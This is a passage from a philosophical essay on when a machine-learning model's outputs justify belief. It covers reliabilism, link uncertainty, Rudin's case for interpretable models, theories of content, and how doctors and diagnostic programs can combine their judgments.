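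A program's record is easier to check in medicine than in lending or sentencing. A biopsy can test a diagnosis within days, and a trial can compare care with and without the program before a hospital adopts it, as the MASAI trial did for mammography. If the program keeps passing such tests with new patients, scanners and hospitals, doctors have a reason to expect that the property it responds to will follow the disease, because fewer and fewer other properties fit all the results.

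### Evidence from outside the program

Besides testing, people can gain confidence in a model from independent evidence that connects it with its subject. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), the philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that people worry too little about whether they have such evidence and too much about whether they can see inside the model. She calls a lack of this evidence "link uncertainty". The uncertainty is low for a network that detects melanoma, because decades of medical research connect the look of a mole with skin cancer. It is high for a network said to detect people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. The two networks may be equally opaque, but only the melanoma network could help people understand its subject.

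Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart reply that this is true only of a weak kind of understanding, and that people cannot use a network to explain something unless they understand the network itself. A more practical difficulty is that Sullivan's evidence is about moles in general, so it shows that a network could detect melanoma from the look of a mole, but not that a particular network does. The Stanford classifier had the same medical research behind it, yet it seems to have treated rulers as a sign of cancer.

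Durán discusses a case in which evidence about the subject matter outweighs a network's high score. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 ID photographs. About 1,120 were of people with no convictions, and the rest were of people who had been convicted or were wanted by the police. The network's AUC, the measure used for the pneumonia network, was 0.954. When Wu and Zhang shuffled the labels at random and trained it again, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that it had not just memorised the photographs. Durán nevertheless denies that the network's output could justify believing that someone is a criminal, because facial traits are no basis for such a belief.

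Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West offered a likely explanation of the score. The two groups of photographs came from different sources, and more of the people without convictions were smiling. If Bergstrom and West are right, S was something like "isn't smiling".

Durán's verdict seems correct, but it shows that his reliabilism depends on more than reliability. He suspects that the network would have done worse on larger and more varied sets of photographs, and a strict reliabilist could simply ask for that test. Durán rejects the network before anyone has run the test, because of what people know about faces and crime. That is sensible, and very close to Sullivan's demand for evidence about the link. It also requires him to treat the output as a claim about criminality, rather than about smiles, before asking whether the network makes such claims reliably.

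### Models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would avoid much of this uncertainty by not using opaque models for important decisions. Her 2019 article *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* argues that explanations added afterwards are bound to be partly wrong. If an explanation matched the network perfectly, the bank could use the explanation instead of the network. If it matches in 90% of cases, one applicant in ten gets an explanation that doesn't reflect how the network made the decision.

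Rudin argues that people don't usually have to give up accuracy to get a model they can read, at least when the inputs are meaningful facts such as age and income. Her best example is a short set of rules that predicts a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three, and predicts no arrest for everybody else. It is about as accurate as COMPAS. She also argues that if a great many different models fit the data about equally well, some of them are probably simple. She therefore sees an opportunity in the abundance of models that D'Amour and colleagues treat as a danger.

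Critics reply that a photograph of a mole is not a list of meaningful facts. Rudin and others have built image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures. A person can see which resemblances affected the result, but it may still be unclear whether two patches resemble each other in colour, texture or something else. Durán and Jongsma wonder whether insisting on interpretable models would defeat the purpose of using AI. Where a readable model really is less accurate, choosing it can also harm people, and London regards a blanket preference for simpler models as a prejudice that can kill. If a readable model finds 88% of cancers and an opaque one finds 90%, choosing the readable one means missing another 200 cancers among every 10,000 patients who have one.

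Rudin seems to be right about sentencing and most lending, where nobody has shown that complex models predict much better than simple ones. London seems to be right about medical images, at least when good trials exist. But a model that people can read may still track the wrong property. Anyone can follow Rudin's rules for predicting arrests, but those rules would be no better than COMPAS at predicting crimes that the police never solve. Readable rules do give people a better chance of noticing the problem, as doctors did when they saw the rule that asthma protects people from dying of pneumonia.

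### Do the two views merge?

Cappelen and Dever suspect that No-Content-Just-Evidence is not a rival to their own view. They conjecture that a full theory of why a system's outputs are good evidence would turn out to be a theory of content. To explain why S can be expected to follow stop signs in new photographs, a reliabilist would have to mention how the designers chose the examples, what the training rewarded and what people use the detector for. Cappelen and Dever hold that these same facts make the output about stop signs.

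Computational reliabilism needs something like content. Durán and Formanek define it for a proposition, p, that is true or false, so someone has to decide which proposition an output stands for before anyone can count its successes or give it a score such as 92%. The program that flagged 110 mortgage applicants was right every time if p was "the applicant will be unprofitable", but made 50 mistakes if p was "the applicant will default".

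Reliabilists also have to say which process's reliability matters. This is called the generality problem, one of the oldest objections to Goldman's theory. When program B assesses a freelancer, the process might be "program B judging an applicant", which is right 92% of the time, or "program B judging a freelancer", which is right 65% of the time. If the bank narrows the description further, to freelancers of the same age on the same street, it will soon have only one case, which is too few to calculate a rate. A theory of what the program responds to would help reliabilists choose a description, because it would identify which circumstances make a difference.

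But the user can supply both the proposition and the description. Scientists who date a tree by its rings have a full theory of how reliable the evidence is. They understand why the count follows the tree's age, and they know that a drought can produce a false ring. Yet if a scientist counts a false ring, the mistake is the scientist's and not the tree's, because the rings are not there to inform anyone.

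The conjecture therefore looks false of evidence in general but plausible for trained networks. Nobody shaped the tree so that its rings would match its age, but designers kept the detector's weights because they made its output match the label "stop sign". On a theory like Millikan's, a history like the detector's turns a reliable sign into something that can be false. So a reliabilist who explains a network's success by its training has described most of what such a theory requires, and might reasonably see little left to argue about. Someone who thinks content requires intentions would still disagree.

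### What accuracy leaves open

A good record justifies a bank or hospital in expecting its program to be right about a certain proportion of people like those in the test. But if the bank tells Lucie that its program is right about 92% of applicants, she learns how often it makes mistakes without being able to show that it made one in her case. *“Just” accuracy?* accepts much of London's account of medicine, but argues that when a system helps to decide who gets scarce medical resources, fairness requires an explanation as well as accuracy. That seems right for loans and prison sentences too. A patient can benefit from lithium without being told how it works, while someone whom a program turns away receives only the decision.

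Stier (2026) raises the same worry about medicine in *Lost in digitalization*. He warns that digital medicine could reduce patients to statistical abstractions, and that people's tendency to assume the computer is right could let a program decide in practice even when a doctor officially makes the decision. He does not predict that this will happen. Durán and Jongsma agree that being justified in believing something does not by itself justify acting on it. Suppose a reliable program finds that a premature baby has an increased risk of a dangerous infection. One doctor may give antibiotics at once, and another may wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both put safety first and both believe the program, so its reliability cannot settle what to do.

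A record also applies only to the task on which it was earned. The pneumonia system accurately predicted who would die under the hospitals' existing care, but using it to choose whom to send home would have been dangerous. A reliabilist can rightly say that each new use needs a new test, but a bank must first recognise that a use is new. If the bank takes "will be unprofitable" to mean "will default", it may think it is using the program exactly as before.

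Recognising individual errors is harder still. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) considers what a doctor should do when a program disagrees. Computational reliabilism suggests deferring to whichever of them is more reliable, but the article thinks that this does not currently solve the problem, partly because most experts stop short of calling such programs superior to doctors. Even a clearly better program would leave something to decide. Suppose a doctor and a program each judge whether 1,000 moles are malignant:

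| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Program right | 800 | 120 |
| Program wrong | 50 | 30 |

The program is right on 92% of the 1,000 moles and the doctor on 85%. They disagree on 170 moles, and the program is right on only 71% of those. A doctor who always defers to the program will be right on 920 moles. A doctor who could overrule 30 of the program's 50 mistakes in these disagreements, without overruling it when it was right, would be right on 950.

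*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) treats this complementarity, in which a person and a program do better together than either does alone, as a further indicator of reliability. A hospital can measure the improvement without any theory of content. But to achieve it, the doctor needs some idea of when the program goes wrong, such as knowing that purple ink leads it to report melanoma. The doctor also has to know whether a disagreement with the program is about the same question. If the program learned its labels from pathologists who defined cancer differently, some of the 50 apparent mistakes may be correct under their definition.
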